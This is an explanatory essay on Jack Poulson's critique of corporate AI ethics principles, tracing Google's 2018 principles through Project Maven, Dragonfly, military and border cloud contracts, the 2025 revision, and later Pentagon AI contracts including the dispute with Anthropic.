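# Jack Poulson's critique of corporate AI ethics principles

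## Google's 2018 AI Principles and Poulson's resignation

Jack Poulson is a mathematician and former Google research scientist who resigned in August 2018 over the company's plan for a censored search engine in China. He has since become a critic of corporate AI ethics principles, which are technology companies' voluntary statements of how they will and will not use artificial intelligence. Poulson argues that such principles do not restrain companies from seeking military, intelligence or surveillance work. In his view, people outside a company need information about what it sells and the legal power to act on that information.

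His argument starts from the AI Principles that Google published on 7 June 2018, after a staff revolt over a Pentagon contract.

### Project Maven

Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven in April 2017. His founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), made the team's first task automating part of the analysis of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State. Computer vision software would find objects in the footage, classify them and alert an analyst. According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, wanted the software to recognize 38 classes of object and hoped it would let one analyst do two or three times as much work. He said that AI would not be selecting targets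 "any time soon". He also said that the Pentagon could build such a system only with commercial partners.

Google became one of those partners in September 2017, working through ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia. The Intercept (2018) described this arrangement as an attempt to conceal the deal. After Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the work in March 2018, Google executives played it down as a $9 million contract, although the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

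About 3,000 employees signed a protest letter in April, which Global News reproduced in full in *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or launch weapons. The signers replied that she had ruled out only a narrow set of direct uses, and that military officials could easily use the technology for those purposes once they had it. They asked Google to cancel the project and to adopt and enforce a public policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

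On 1 June 2018 Greene told her staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Work would continue until then, and the company did not promise to refuse other military AI contracts.

### What Google ruled out

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced the AI Principles six days later. Google called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". They consisted of seven objectives, such as being socially beneficial and accountable to people, and a list of four kinds of application for which Google would not design or deploy AI:

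- Technologies likely to cause "overall harm". Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks".
- Weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury.
- Technologies that collect or use information for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms".
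- Anything "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Pichai added that Google would continue to work with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Google's ban on weapons was much narrower than the ban on warfare technology that the protesters had asked for. It is unclear whether the new rules would have kept Google out of Maven. Software that identifies vehicles in drone footage can help someone aim a missile, but its maker can say that its principal purpose is to save analysts' time.

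Mcgregor and Ng (2018) also saw this gap, writing in *Google's new principles on AI need to be better at protecting human rights* that Google offered few specifics on how it would keep its promises. They found no independent oversight and no way for people whose rights Google had harmed to bring a claim. Google had promised "appropriate" human control of its AI without explaining who would decide what was appropriate. The list stood until February 2025, when Google removed the explicit pledge on weapons and surveillance (Fortune, 2026).

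### Project Dragonfly

Poulson had joined Google in May 2016 after working as an assistant professor of mathematics at Stanford. He worked to improve the accuracy of search across many languages and was not involved in Maven or Dragonfly. *Jack Poulson*, a case study by AIWI, an organization that supports whistleblowers in AI, reports that Maven had troubled him. But he left over Dragonfly, a consumer product for the Chinese market with no military customer.

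Google ran a censored search engine in China from 2006 to 2010, then closed it, citing limits on free speech and the hacking of Gmail accounts. On 1 August 2018, The Intercept (2018) revealed that the company was preparing to return with an Android app, code-named Dragonfly, that would remove results the Chinese government considered sensitive. It reported that only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees had known about the project. Poulson learned of it from the press, though his own work on foreign-language queries could have gone into the product without his knowledge. Around 1,400 employees signed a letter saying they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their own work. They objected that Google had decided in secret and that the project had gone ahead even with the AI Principles in place, Meyer (2018) reported in Fortune.

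Most of Google's source code is open to all its engineers, and after the leak they searched it. Poulson described their findings in a December 2018 essay for The Intercept. One blacklist of search terms contained "human rights" and "Nobel prize". Someone had written code to show Chinese air quality data only from an unnamed source in Beijing. The system also tied searches to users' phone numbers. Poulson had given more detail in a 24 September letter to US senators, which appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Hearing 115-893*. He wrote that a prototype interface would have let a Chinese joint venture company look up a person's searches by phone number, and that the blacklist included the Mandarin for "student protest" and a very large number of phrases about Xi Jinping and other party figures.

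These claims are fairly solid. Poulson signed his name to them and told the senators that he could verify them directly. Ten days earlier, The Intercept's *Google China Prototype Links Searches to Phone Numbers* (2018) had reported much the same from unnamed sources, but those sources may have been colleagues who had read the same code, so the two accounts can't be treated as fully independent. Google said publicly that the work was exploratory and not close to a launch, which does not contradict any of the details. The air quality claim is less certain because the code fixed only where the figures would come from, and the fear that they would understate pollution rested on the Chinese government's past record.

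Poulson's account of the privacy review is weaker evidence, because he was passing on somebody else's judgment. He told the senators of a "catastrophic failure" in Google's internal review, which one of the reviewers had called "actively subverted". The Intercept's *Former Google Scientist Tells Senate to Act* reported that privacy staff had approved parts of the code on the understanding that it involved no user data. When they looked again after the leak, they found that the system recorded users' phone numbers, movements, IP addresses and the links they clicked, and concluded that the Dragonfly engineers had deliberately misled them. Google's director of security and privacy later disputed reports that the company had cut such teams out of the project, saying she had seen no sidelining. If the reviewers were right, the project team got past Google's internal review by misdescribing its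 product, and the published principles provided no other check.

### The clause and the resignation letter

Poulson gave notice in a six-page document that he circulated inside Google on 20 August; his last day was 31 August. The Intercept published the full letter on 19 September. He wrote that he was resigning to avoid "contributing to, or profiting from, the erosion of protection for dissidents", and warned that other governments would use Google's concessions in China to press their own demands. He later called this international argument the letter's central thesis in an interview with Taghabon (2018) in *Google and Censorship*. He said it is hard to believe that a US company will protect labor organizers or Black Lives Matter protesters at home if it gives up something as unambiguous as human rights activism because a government asks.

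Poulson specifically charged that Dragonfly broke the human rights clause of the AI Principles, and in his letter he also invoked the surveillance clause. Google had some grounds to contest this. Poulson told the Senate that Google had promised not to design or deploy "any technology" that the clause forbade, but the promise covered only AI, and a list of banned words is not AI. Google's search engine does use AI, however, and according to AIWI, so did the prototype. The human rights clause also depends on a technology's purpose. Google could say that Dragonfly's purpose was to give people in China a better search engine, and that censorship was a condition of operating there. Mcgregor and Ng had pointed out that international standards for business cover the effects of a company's actions as well as their purpose, but Google had not written its rule that way. Google had also promised, under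 its first objective, to respect "cultural, social, and legal norms in the countries where we operate", which a manager could cite in favor of the project.

The phone number lookup is the hardest part to defend on any of these grounds. Users don't need it to get search results, and its evident use is to find out what a particular person has been searching for. Google promised not to design or deploy such tools, so the fact that the app never launched is a weak defense.

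### Management's replies

On his second-to-last evening at Google, Poulson met Jeff Dean, the head of its AI research. By Poulson's account, Dean said that Google would censor only a small number of queries and that Chinese surveillance was comparable to warrants under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Under that US law, a court secretly authorizes surveillance of suspected foreign agents.

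Dean's comparison has some merit. Google complies with secret orders in the United States, so it cannot claim to keep all user data from all governments, and American surveillance law has many critics. But Google's rule referred to internationally accepted norms, and spying by another country does not show that China's practice meets them. Even a secret warrant has to go before a judge. Dean would have had to identify a similar restraint in China, and Poulson does not report that he did. Meanwhile, fourteen human rights organizations had taken the opposite view in Amnesty International's *Open Letter to Google on Reported Plans to Launch a Censored Search Engine* (2018), telling Pichai that Google would be "actively participating" in violations of free expression and privacy.

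Pichai discussed the search engine's reach publicly on 15 October, at a conference run by Wired. *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Finally Opens Up About That Censored Search Service* (Meyer, 2018) quotes him as saying that Google could serve "well over 99%" of queries in China. He said it could also give people real information about cancer where they now found fake treatments. Google valued free expression and privacy, he said, but "we also follow the rule of law", according to the South China Morning Post's *Google CEO says China search engine would serve "99% of queries"*.

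The figure may well be right, but it is a weak defense because most searches anywhere are about shopping, the weather, homework or health. A censor could remove every result about political dissent and still leave more than 99 percent of queries alone. If there were a billion queries a day, one percent would be ten million. Poulson replied that human rights and basic political speech "are not an ignorable edge case". The percentage is also irrelevant to surveillance, since the system tied both harmless and forbidden searches to phone numbers.

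The cancer example is a better argument, and people who care about Chinese users can reasonably disagree about it. John Hennessy, chair of Google's parent company Alphabet, said that whether those users would benefit on net was a legitimate question and that he didn't know the answer. But the argument depends on weighing benefits against harms. Google's first objective and its rule on overall harm allowed for that weighing, while its human rights clause made no exception for it. Hennessy also conceded that "anybody who does business in China compromises some of their core values", and Poulson accepted that statement as true.

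### Who decides what the principles mean

In the remarks Poulson reports, neither Dean nor Pichai explained how Dragonfly fitted the AI Principles. Poulson told the Senate that the project was well under way when Google published them. Perhaps the leadership thought the clause did not apply, thought Dragonfly complied with it, or did not consider the matter at all. Employees and outsiders could not find out which. The first premise of Poulson's case is that a company that writes its own principles is also the only body that decides what they mean. He had chosen the clause that left Google the least freedom, because it referred to standards set elsewhere. He told Taghabon that human rights are better defined than ethics, and ethics better than politics. Even so, Google could decline to discuss the matter. In remarks collected in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google employees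 are quitting over the company's secretive China search project*, he said he was offended that Google had given no weight to a consensus among human rights groups.

The end of Maven fits the premise too. In an email obtained by The Intercept (2019), Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, confirmed that the contract would lapse. He added that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google had approved the new vendor through its internal ethics review, and Walker called the handover consistent with the AI Principles. That may have been a fair reading, since renting out basic computing power is quite different from building image recognition for drones. But he named neither the vendor nor the workloads, so outsiders could not check his claim.

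Google did give up Maven, and later in 2018 it passed on a large Pentagon cloud contract. In July 2019 a Google executive told the Senate that the company had terminated Dragonfly, though he made no commitment against future censorship projects in China. Leaks, staff protest and questions from Congress preceded Dragonfly's termination, and it is difficult to separate their influence from that of the written principles. Pichai denied that employee pressure had decided the military contracts. "We don't run the company by holding referendums," he said. His statement implies that management makes these decisions and interprets the principles.

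In 2018 Poulson was still asking Google to keep its commitments. When he went public, he said of the company's ethical red lines, "We already wrote some down, but now we seem to be ..." He asked the Senate committee for wider reforms and for an inquiry into how Google was meeting the privacy commitments in its principles. He ended his December essay by quoting the human rights clause and calling for forthright answers. His tone was already hardening. That same month he told Taghabon that the technology industry's progressive image was largely marketing, though he did not yet say the same of the AI Principles.

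In 2019 he founded Tech Inquiry, a nonprofit that researches the contracts, funding and partnerships between technology companies and government agencies, including the military. He has run it as its volunteer executive director while working as an independent journalist.

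## What contract records show about the principles

Poulson's argument depends on three premises besides Google's power to interpret its own rules. The first is that the principles leave most government work open to the company. The second is that the public can't easily see Google's part in a project when it sells through other firms or sells general cloud services. The third is that outsiders can't check whether the company is keeping its promises. Poulson has collected contract records relevant to each premise, and some of them don't fit his argument well.

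### The 2020 contract study

Tech Inquiry first filed freedom of information requests for contracts between Silicon Valley companies and the Pentagon. Replies were slow, few and heavily redacted, so Poulson turned to the Federal Procurement Data System, the US government's public database of contract awards. He published the results in July 2020 in *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*.

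Poulson mainly disputed the claim that Silicon Valley had abandoned the military. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and several executives had attacked Google for refusing to work on weapons, and critics had called the refusal treasonous. Poulson defended Google, writing that the weapons and intelligence community had overreacted to a company "democratically deciding to not contribute to weapons systems". He was referring to the staff protests that had produced the principles, though Pichai would probably not have accepted the word "democratically".

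The study covered awards that 26 agencies signed or modified between the start of 2016 and 4 July 2020. Most were military, intelligence or law enforcement agencies, though the list also included the tax service and the foreign aid agency. Poulson wanted to rank companies by the value of their contracts, but the database gives three values for each award. The obligated amount is what the government has legally committed to spend. The current value includes the options it has exercised so far, and the potential value assumes it will exercise all of them. In a consistent record, obligated ≤ current ≤ potential.

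The gap between these figures can be very large. Poulson's example was the Pentagon's Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) cloud contract, which Google had decided not to pursue in 2018 and Microsoft won in October 2019. The original record shows $0 obligated and a potential value of $10 billion. The Pentagon's chief information officer said the winner could count on only $1 million over two years, and a follow-on award listed $1 million on all three measures.

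Poulson concluded that no single measure of a contract's value was reliable. The records also contain many errors, and he cited a government audit that had found fewer than one percent of awards fully consistent. He therefore ranked every company at each agency by obligated amount, current value and potential value, and kept its best rank. IBM, for instance, came 2nd, 3rd and 19th on these measures at Customs and Border Protection, so he ranked it 2nd.

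This rule can overstate how much a company receives from its contracts. The ceiling value of the JEDI contract alone put Microsoft second among direct contractors at the Defense Information Systems Agency. But the Pentagon canceled the contract in 2021, as HSToday reported, and Microsoft never received most of the money.

Poulson then looked for products that companies had sold through intermediaries. He searched award descriptions for names such as "azure" or "govcloud", removed false matches by hand, estimated how much of each award had gone to the company, and ranked the companies again. The table shows the number of awards he kept for each company and its best rank at any agency.

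| Company | Awards through other firms | Best rank at any agency |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6,860 | 1st |
| Amazon | 477 | 7th |
| Google | 384 | 123rd |
| Facebook | 172 | 96th |
| Palantir | 26 | 14th |
| Anduril | 0 | 49th |

The counts are a poor measure of military importance. Anduril builds surveillance towers and drones for the government but had none of the counted awards, because it sells directly. Of Microsoft's 6,860 awards, 6,417 were unrelated to cloud computing, and Poulson's search terms included "windows licenses". One award might cover a batch of office software and another the computing for a whole agency. Poulson also included some awards that only mentioned a company, though he assigned it none of the money.

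Google ranked low. Resales of its office software put it among the FBI's top 500 suppliers, and it never ranked higher than 123rd anywhere. Since Poulson's rule uses each company's best result, the low rank is hard to attribute to his method. However, the method misses contracts that agencies keep out of the database and sales that contracting officers did not describe by product name, so Google's real share could have been larger.

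Poulson wrote that Facebook, Apple and Twitter seemed to be the only well-known technology companies staying out of major military and law enforcement contracts. His rankings do not separate Google from that group. Apple's best rank was 159th, and Facebook, which sold advertising to the government's foreign broadcasting agency, ranked above Google. He therefore needed other evidence to count Google as a military supplier.

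### Work the principles left open

In May 2020, Google's cloud business hired the executive director of the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had chaired. About two weeks later, a sister organization, the Defense Innovation Unit, gave Google a contract for secure cloud management. Poulson concluded that Google had settled on supporting the Pentagon's cloud computing and cybersecurity while avoiding direct work on weapons.

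Larger deals followed while the 2018 principles were still in force. In late 2020 the CIA chose Google as one of five suppliers for a cloud contract with a ceiling in the billions of dollars. In December 2022 Google won a share of JEDI's replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Copp and O'Brien (2022) reported that it would give military personnel access to unclassified, secret and top-secret data. As with JEDI, the contract's $9 billion value was a ceiling, and the Pentagon committed no money when it signed.

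Google did keep taking military contracts, and it never hid this. On the day he published the principles, Pichai promised to keep working with the military. Poulson quoted that promise in a note to his 2020 report and added that Google's position should surprise nobody. The contracts therefore show how little of the Pentagon's business the rule covered, not that Google broke it. Google had promised to restrict only its AI, and a military cloud can hold targeting data as easily as payroll records.

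However, a company that sells cloud storage to the army but refuses to build its weapons has accepted a real restraint, even if a narrow one. The principles left room for other military work, which supports Poulson against anyone who thinks Google withdrew from military work but does not show that the weapons ban was meaningless.

### Sales through other firms

In July 2020, Poulson told the radio program Marketplace that subcontracting deals go unnoticed and that "it's purposefully obscured" (Stewart, 2020, *Contracts between Big Tech and the military can fly under the radar*). His example was Project Maven, which Google had worked on through ECS Federal. The federal procurement records he had seen did not mention Google.

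Technology firms also have a more ordinary reason to work through contractors. Government purchasing is slow and complicated, and Breaking Defense's *Silicon Valley Giants — Not Start-Ups — Dominate DoD Tech $$* pointed out that specialist contractors let these firms sell to a Pentagon they could not otherwise reach. The article added that the arrangement creates "a false sense of distance" between a firm's commercial and military business. Contract records can show that distance, but they can't establish that a company wanted it. For Maven, the evidence of concealment came from leaks and reporting.

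Poulson returned to Maven in September 2021 with *Easy as PAI (Publicly Available Information)*. His 2020 study had relied on the descriptions of prime contracts, which a firm holds directly with an agency. Poulson (2021) added a second government source that lists payments to subcontractors. He identified three Maven contracts held by ECS Federal, code-named Kubera, Pavement and Avalanche, and added up what each subcontractor had received. Microsoft had received the most, $31.6 million, for work that included analyzing drone video. Clarifai, a startup, had received $25.2 million, partly to develop facial recognition. Palantir had received $24.2 million and Amazon $19.2 million.

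Some independent evidence supports this picture. The Pentagon's inspector general found that ECS Federal held three of the four contracts awarded for Maven between September 2018 and February 2020, according to C4ISRNET. Two of the three contracts Poulson cites fit those dates, and the third, Avalanche, began in April 2020.

Google was missing from the list, even though the Pentagon had confirmed that Google worked under ECS Federal. Poulson suggested that its payments might be undisclosed, or might have gone through Carahsoft, a reseller that carries Google products and had supplied an object detection algorithm. A simpler possibility is that Google worked under an earlier contract. Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead ‘Project Maven’ Move Within DOD* reported that ECS Federal had been Maven's main contractor since September 2017, a year before the earliest contract Poulson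 examined began. The Carahsoft payments began in May 2020, more than a year after Google's Maven contract was due to end, so they are poor evidence of Google's original role.

The findings reveal more about what happened after Google left. Larger and smaller companies took over the image recognition, and hardly anyone noticed until Poulson added up the payments. Even his improved method would miss some involvement. A later Maven contractor ran some of its work on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Because Google was selling a general service to a private customer, the sale need not appear in any list of Maven subcontractors. The Intercept reported that Google's email about the arrangement did not explain how the company would earn money from it.

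### The border contract

A contract with US Customs and Border Protection involved both problems. In August 2020 the agency accepted a proposal to use Google Cloud and bought the service through Thundercat Technology, a reseller in Virginia. Tech Inquiry obtained the documents through a freedom of information request, and The Intercept reported on them that October.

The buyer was the agency's innovation team, which was testing technology for a "virtual wall" of surveillance towers and drones on the Mexican border. The agency said in its statement of work that it planned to use Google Cloud for projects such as language processing, translation and the "Andril" image camera. The agency confirmed that "Andril" was a misspelling of Anduril, whose towers spot people and vehicles and send their location to border agents. The documents also listed Google's machine learning tools among the features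 the agency wanted.

Poulson said the contract showed that Google was comfortable with the surveillance of migrants despite its principles. He accused the company of enjoying the high profits of cloud services while "avoiding any accountability for the impacts".

The documents were less definite and did not explain how Google's software would work with Anduril's cameras. A statement of work also describes what an agency plans to do. Poulson later wrote in *Easy as PAI* that the document had committed the agency to processing thermal images from Anduril's towers with Google's AI. The passage The Intercept quoted is less specific and lists the camera among innovation projects.

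Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that Google had no projects connected with immigration enforcement on the Mexican border. Elias (2020), in *Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian tells employees it isn’t helping*, quoted him from a transcript that Google confirmed. Kurian said that the statement of work listed many programs the agency might be testing, and that the agency had assured Google it was not testing the products for border enforcement.

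Kurian's answer may have been accurate, but it relied on a customer's word about its own conduct, and Google declined to say more. Some activists doubted the assurance and wanted Google to investigate properly, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Contracts suggest Google AI technology may be used for virtual border wall*. In 2019, more than 1,000 employees had already asked the company to refuse cloud contracts with the border and immigration agencies on human rights grounds. Kurian denied that Google was doing such work, so his reply did not address whether it would break the principles.

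In 2025 The Intercept's *Google Is Helping the Trump Administration Deploy AI Along the Mexican Border* drew on new documents that described a different project in much more detail. The plan was to upgrade 50 older towers in Arizona, built by the Israeli company Elbit, with up to 100 cameras. Software from IBM and the company Equitus would detect people and vehicles. Google Cloud would host the Equitus software and act as the hub for the video data.

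Google replied that it "is not on the contract" and that customers could buy its standard computing, storage and networking for their own use, much as they might use a mobile network. This is partly persuasive, because other companies were supplying the image recognition and Google's 2018 rules had covered only AI. Google had also dropped its pledge on surveillance by then. The comparison with a mobile network is weaker when it comes to control, because software on Google's servers depends on a continuing connection to Google, and The Intercept argued that the company could easily cut the agency off.

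The 2025 plan bears out Poulson's point about general cloud services. Google could be central to a surveillance system and still truthfully tell the public that it had no contract for that system. The plan does not prove that Kurian was wrong in 2020, because the towers, vendors and date were all different.

### Google's internal reviews

Google wrote in its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* that its central team had carried out hundreds of ethics reviews that year. Reviewers could approve a project, approve it with recommendations or ask for a more thorough rework. Most projects could launch once their teams had applied the reviewers' suggestions. The cloud business had its own process, with two kinds of assessment.

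Some reviews had consequences. Google held back Imagen, a system that makes pictures from text, because tests had found social biases and other risks. LaMDA, an experimental chatbot model, went through eleven reviews. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviews are ineffective, since a reviewer may approve a product after getting the team to fix it.

The case studies in Google's report cover image generation, gender bias in translation and a scale of skin tones. To illustrate how it reviewed surveillance, Google chose a dataset that maps land use from satellite images. These examples don't show how the company would judge military or border work, such as cloud services for the armed forces or a tower used to watch migrants.

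The surveillance guidance also came late. In 2018 Google forbade surveillance that violates international norms, and in 2020 the border agency bought its cloud services. In 2022 Google was still exploring which norms were relevant and piloting a framework in which reviewers looked at the end use, then the user, then possible safeguards such as contract terms or face blurring. Reviewers may have had other guidance before then.

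Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher who had helped organize the Maven protests, made the same complaint about the border contract. She told The Intercept that the review process was almost entirely closed to workers and the public, and asked who was actually making the decisions. Outsiders occasionally find out through a leak or a records request. Government secrecy makes this harder, since the CIA contract does not appear in public procurement records and the Pentagon later deleted its record of Pavement.

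Poulson's criticism can apply even to a company that sincerely follows its own ethics code. This distinguishes it from an accusation of ethics washing, which is the practice of presenting ethics codes or boards as restraint when they do not change what a company does. That accusation fails where a code does change the company's conduct, as Google's reviews did with Imagen. Poulson can accept that example and still object that nobody outside Google can find out how it applies the code to government customers, or make it apply the code differently.

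### Whether the principles stopped Maven and JEDI

The strongest evidence against Poulson's critique is that Google gave up military work, first Project Maven and then a chance at the $10 billion JEDI contract. Anyone who says that principles never restrain a company has to explain both decisions.

Maven is the easier case, because Google promised not to renew the contract six days before it published the principles. Poulson got this backwards in his 2020 report, writing that Google made the promise because of its new commitment on weapons. Managers were probably drafting the principles when they decided not to renew, so the principles and the decision can't be wholly separate, but a staff revolt came before both.

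When Google left the competition for JEDI in October 2018, it said that it "couldn't be assured" the contract would align with its AI principles, and that parts of the work were beyond its current government certifications, according to Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*. Firstpost reported that Google had provisional approval to handle data of "moderate" sensitivity, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearance. *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract* (Detrick, 2018) reported that Google also disliked the plan to choose a single winner, and that it withdrew four days before bids were due.

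Poulson has given two accounts of this episode. In one, the April 2019 New York Times opinion piece *I Used to Work for Google. I Am a Conscientious Objector*, he credited the staff. He wrote that a group of engineers had kept Google from taking an Air Force contract by refusing to build an "air gap", a form of isolation that federal security rules required. Their example inspired the campaign against Maven, and the end of Maven, together with the missing certifications, then led Google to leave JEDI. "In Maven and JEDI, internal organizing was a success," he wrote, and Google had cited the principles as its reason for leaving JEDI.

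By July 2020, Poulson no longer credited Google's staff for the company's withdrawal from bidding on the JEDI contract. He pointed instead to Google's missing certifications and the near-certainty that Amazon or Microsoft would win, and described Google as "limiting embarrassment from a loss".

The two accounts are closer than they sound, because both mention the certifications. If engineers refuse to build security features, a company may be unable to qualify for a contract, which gives it a good reason to withdraw before it loses. Poulson did not make that connection for JEDI. His later wording implies that Google would have bid if it had expected to win, but he offered no internal document to show this.

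Google's later conduct gives his 2020 reading some support. Edwards (2018) reported in October that Aileen Black, a Google executive, had said the company was "heavily pursuing" Pentagon contracts open to several cloud providers. Four years later, Google accepted a share of JEDI's replacement under the same principles. If those principles had ruled out running a cloud for the Pentagon, Google should have refused again.

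The change may have an innocent explanation. A sole supplier might have had to accept whatever the Pentagon asked for, including work on weapons. Under the new contract, the Pentagon places individual orders with four companies, so Google could more easily avoid orders it objects to. If so, Google's worry about the principles in 2018 was sincere, and the new format addressed it. The public does not know whether Google has ever turned down an order.

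JEDI is weak evidence for either side, because Google had commercial reasons to leave as well as the ethical one it gave. The ban on weapons is a stronger counterexample. Google had the skills to compete for more work like Maven, and two years later Poulson counted it among the companies without recent weapons contracts. He valued Google's refusal enough to defend it against the Pentagon's supporters. The records don't show whether managers were following the written rule or avoiding another revolt.

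## Published principles compared with contract terms

Google's ban on weapons was a published principle, so Google could repeal it without asking anyone. A company can also write such a limit into a customer contract, and a legislature can impose one by law.

| Kind of limit | Who can change it | Who can see it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published principle | The company alone | Everyone | The company, under pressure from staff and critics |
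| Contract term | The parties, by agreement | The parties, and outsiders who obtain the records | Either party, if it learns of a breach |
| Law | The legislature | Everyone, although officials may keep their reading of it secret | Courts and public authorities, whether or not the company agrees |

A contract term is firmer than a principle because neither side can drop it alone, but this also restricts the company. In 2018 protesters wanted Google to cancel Project Maven at once. Trope argues in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that Google probably had no right to do so. Federal contracts commonly require a contractor to keep working during a dispute, and a company that stops can hurt its chances of winning later awards. Trope could not be sure that Google's contract had such a clause, because the contract isn't public.

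Laws can also fail, as in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the US government had obtained the phone records of millions of Americans. The law let the government collect records relevant to a terrorism investigation, and officials had told a secret court that everyone's records qualified, according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*.

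Poulson does not appear to have commented publicly on the military AI deals of 2025 and 2026. The analysis below applies his argument to those deals and does not report his view.

### Google's 2025 revision

On 4 February 2025, Google removed all four limits it had published in 2018. Three senators wrote to Pichai that the blog post announcing the new principles did not mention the removal, and asked him to explain the decision in writing by 7 March (Senator Markey's office, 2025).

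Google's executives gave general reasons. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* quotes them as describing a "global competition" for leadership in AI and wanting "core values like freedom, equality, and respect for human rights" to guide its development. Competition may explain why Google wanted more national security work, but not why it also had to drop its clause on human rights, which Poulson had quoted against Dragonfly.

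Some of that clause's wording survived. Google now promises "appropriate human oversight" to keep its work in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". In 2018, Google used the same phrase to define applications it would not build. The phrase is now a goal for Google's own oversight, so employees can no longer use it to point to a kind of product that the company has ruled out. Human Rights Watch did not know how closely Google had followed the old rules, but noted that workers had at least been able to cite them. The 2018 principles were therefore somewhat useful to staff even without an outside enforcer, and staff lost that benefit when management changed the text.

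Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, once had a stronger safeguard in a contract. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said that the 2014 agreement to sell DeepMind to Google ruled out military and intelligence uses of its technology. That term did not last either. After the sale Google owned the other party, so nobody independent was left to insist on it. Hassabis co-wrote the February 2025 announcement and later said that "nothing's changed about our principles", according to Alex Turner in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, pointed out to colleagues that this could not be true.

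### The July 2025 contracts

Five months after the revision, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The public learned little more until September 2026, after The Intercept sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act and received more than 400 pages.

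According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, all four companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". The companies would also advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, forecast the risks of their own future models and take part in simulated crises. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats. Google was to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and teach seminars on "responsible AI".

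The companies were therefore helping to shape the military's use of AI as well as selling it software. The records are less clear about weapons. The contracts mention refining models for "autonomous systems", which Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept cast doubt on the limits that some of the companies claimed to uphold. However, the term can cover both a drone that fires by itself and one that only navigates home by itself. Descriptions of what the companies delivered might show which kind of system was involved, but the government redacted the descriptions it added in later versions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

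The government also blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of an OpenAI amendment dated 27 February 2026. The Google and xAI papers contain no such section, but this is weak evidence of a difference between the companies, because the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks. Poulson's third premise, that outsiders can't check whether a company is keeping its promises, fits these contracts well, since even a successful lawsuit did not reveal the terms that matter most.

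### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's Claude was the first model of its kind on the military's classified networks. The company's terms for the Pentagon allowed many uses, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

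In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this standard a general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract within 180 days, as AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* recounts. Such a clause lets the Pentagon use a model for anything the law permits, even if the company's own rules forbid it.

The Pentagon's main argument was about who should decide. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said that the military's rules could not be "in the hands of one private company" (Toh and Mullins, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, 2026). Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. Officials also complained of gray areas that would make the limits unworkable, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him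 the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. An officer can't reasonably wait for a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and said his company had never objected to a particular operation. He argued Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic also said AI had made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

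Michael's argument is good against a supplier that wants a say in individual operations, but weaker against one that announces in advance what it won't provide, since the buyer can go elsewhere. Thayer (2026) takes the Pentagon's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, but accepts that a company may decline the government's business. Thayer objects to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over lawful uses of it. That uncertainty was real, because the military had come to rely on Claude.

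The last disagreement was narrower than the public argument. Understanding AI, drawing on reporting in The Atlantic, says the Pentagon offered to rule out mass surveillance and fully autonomous killing, but with qualifiers such as "as appropriate". The Pentagon eventually agreed to drop the qualifiers, but still wanted to use Claude to analyze bulk data about Americans, such as their locations and credit card purchases. Michael gave a different account, saying that Anthropic's wording would have stopped staff from searching LinkedIn. Both accounts suggest that the word "lawful" was the difficulty, because the two sides disagreed about what the government should be free to do with data it could legally obtain.

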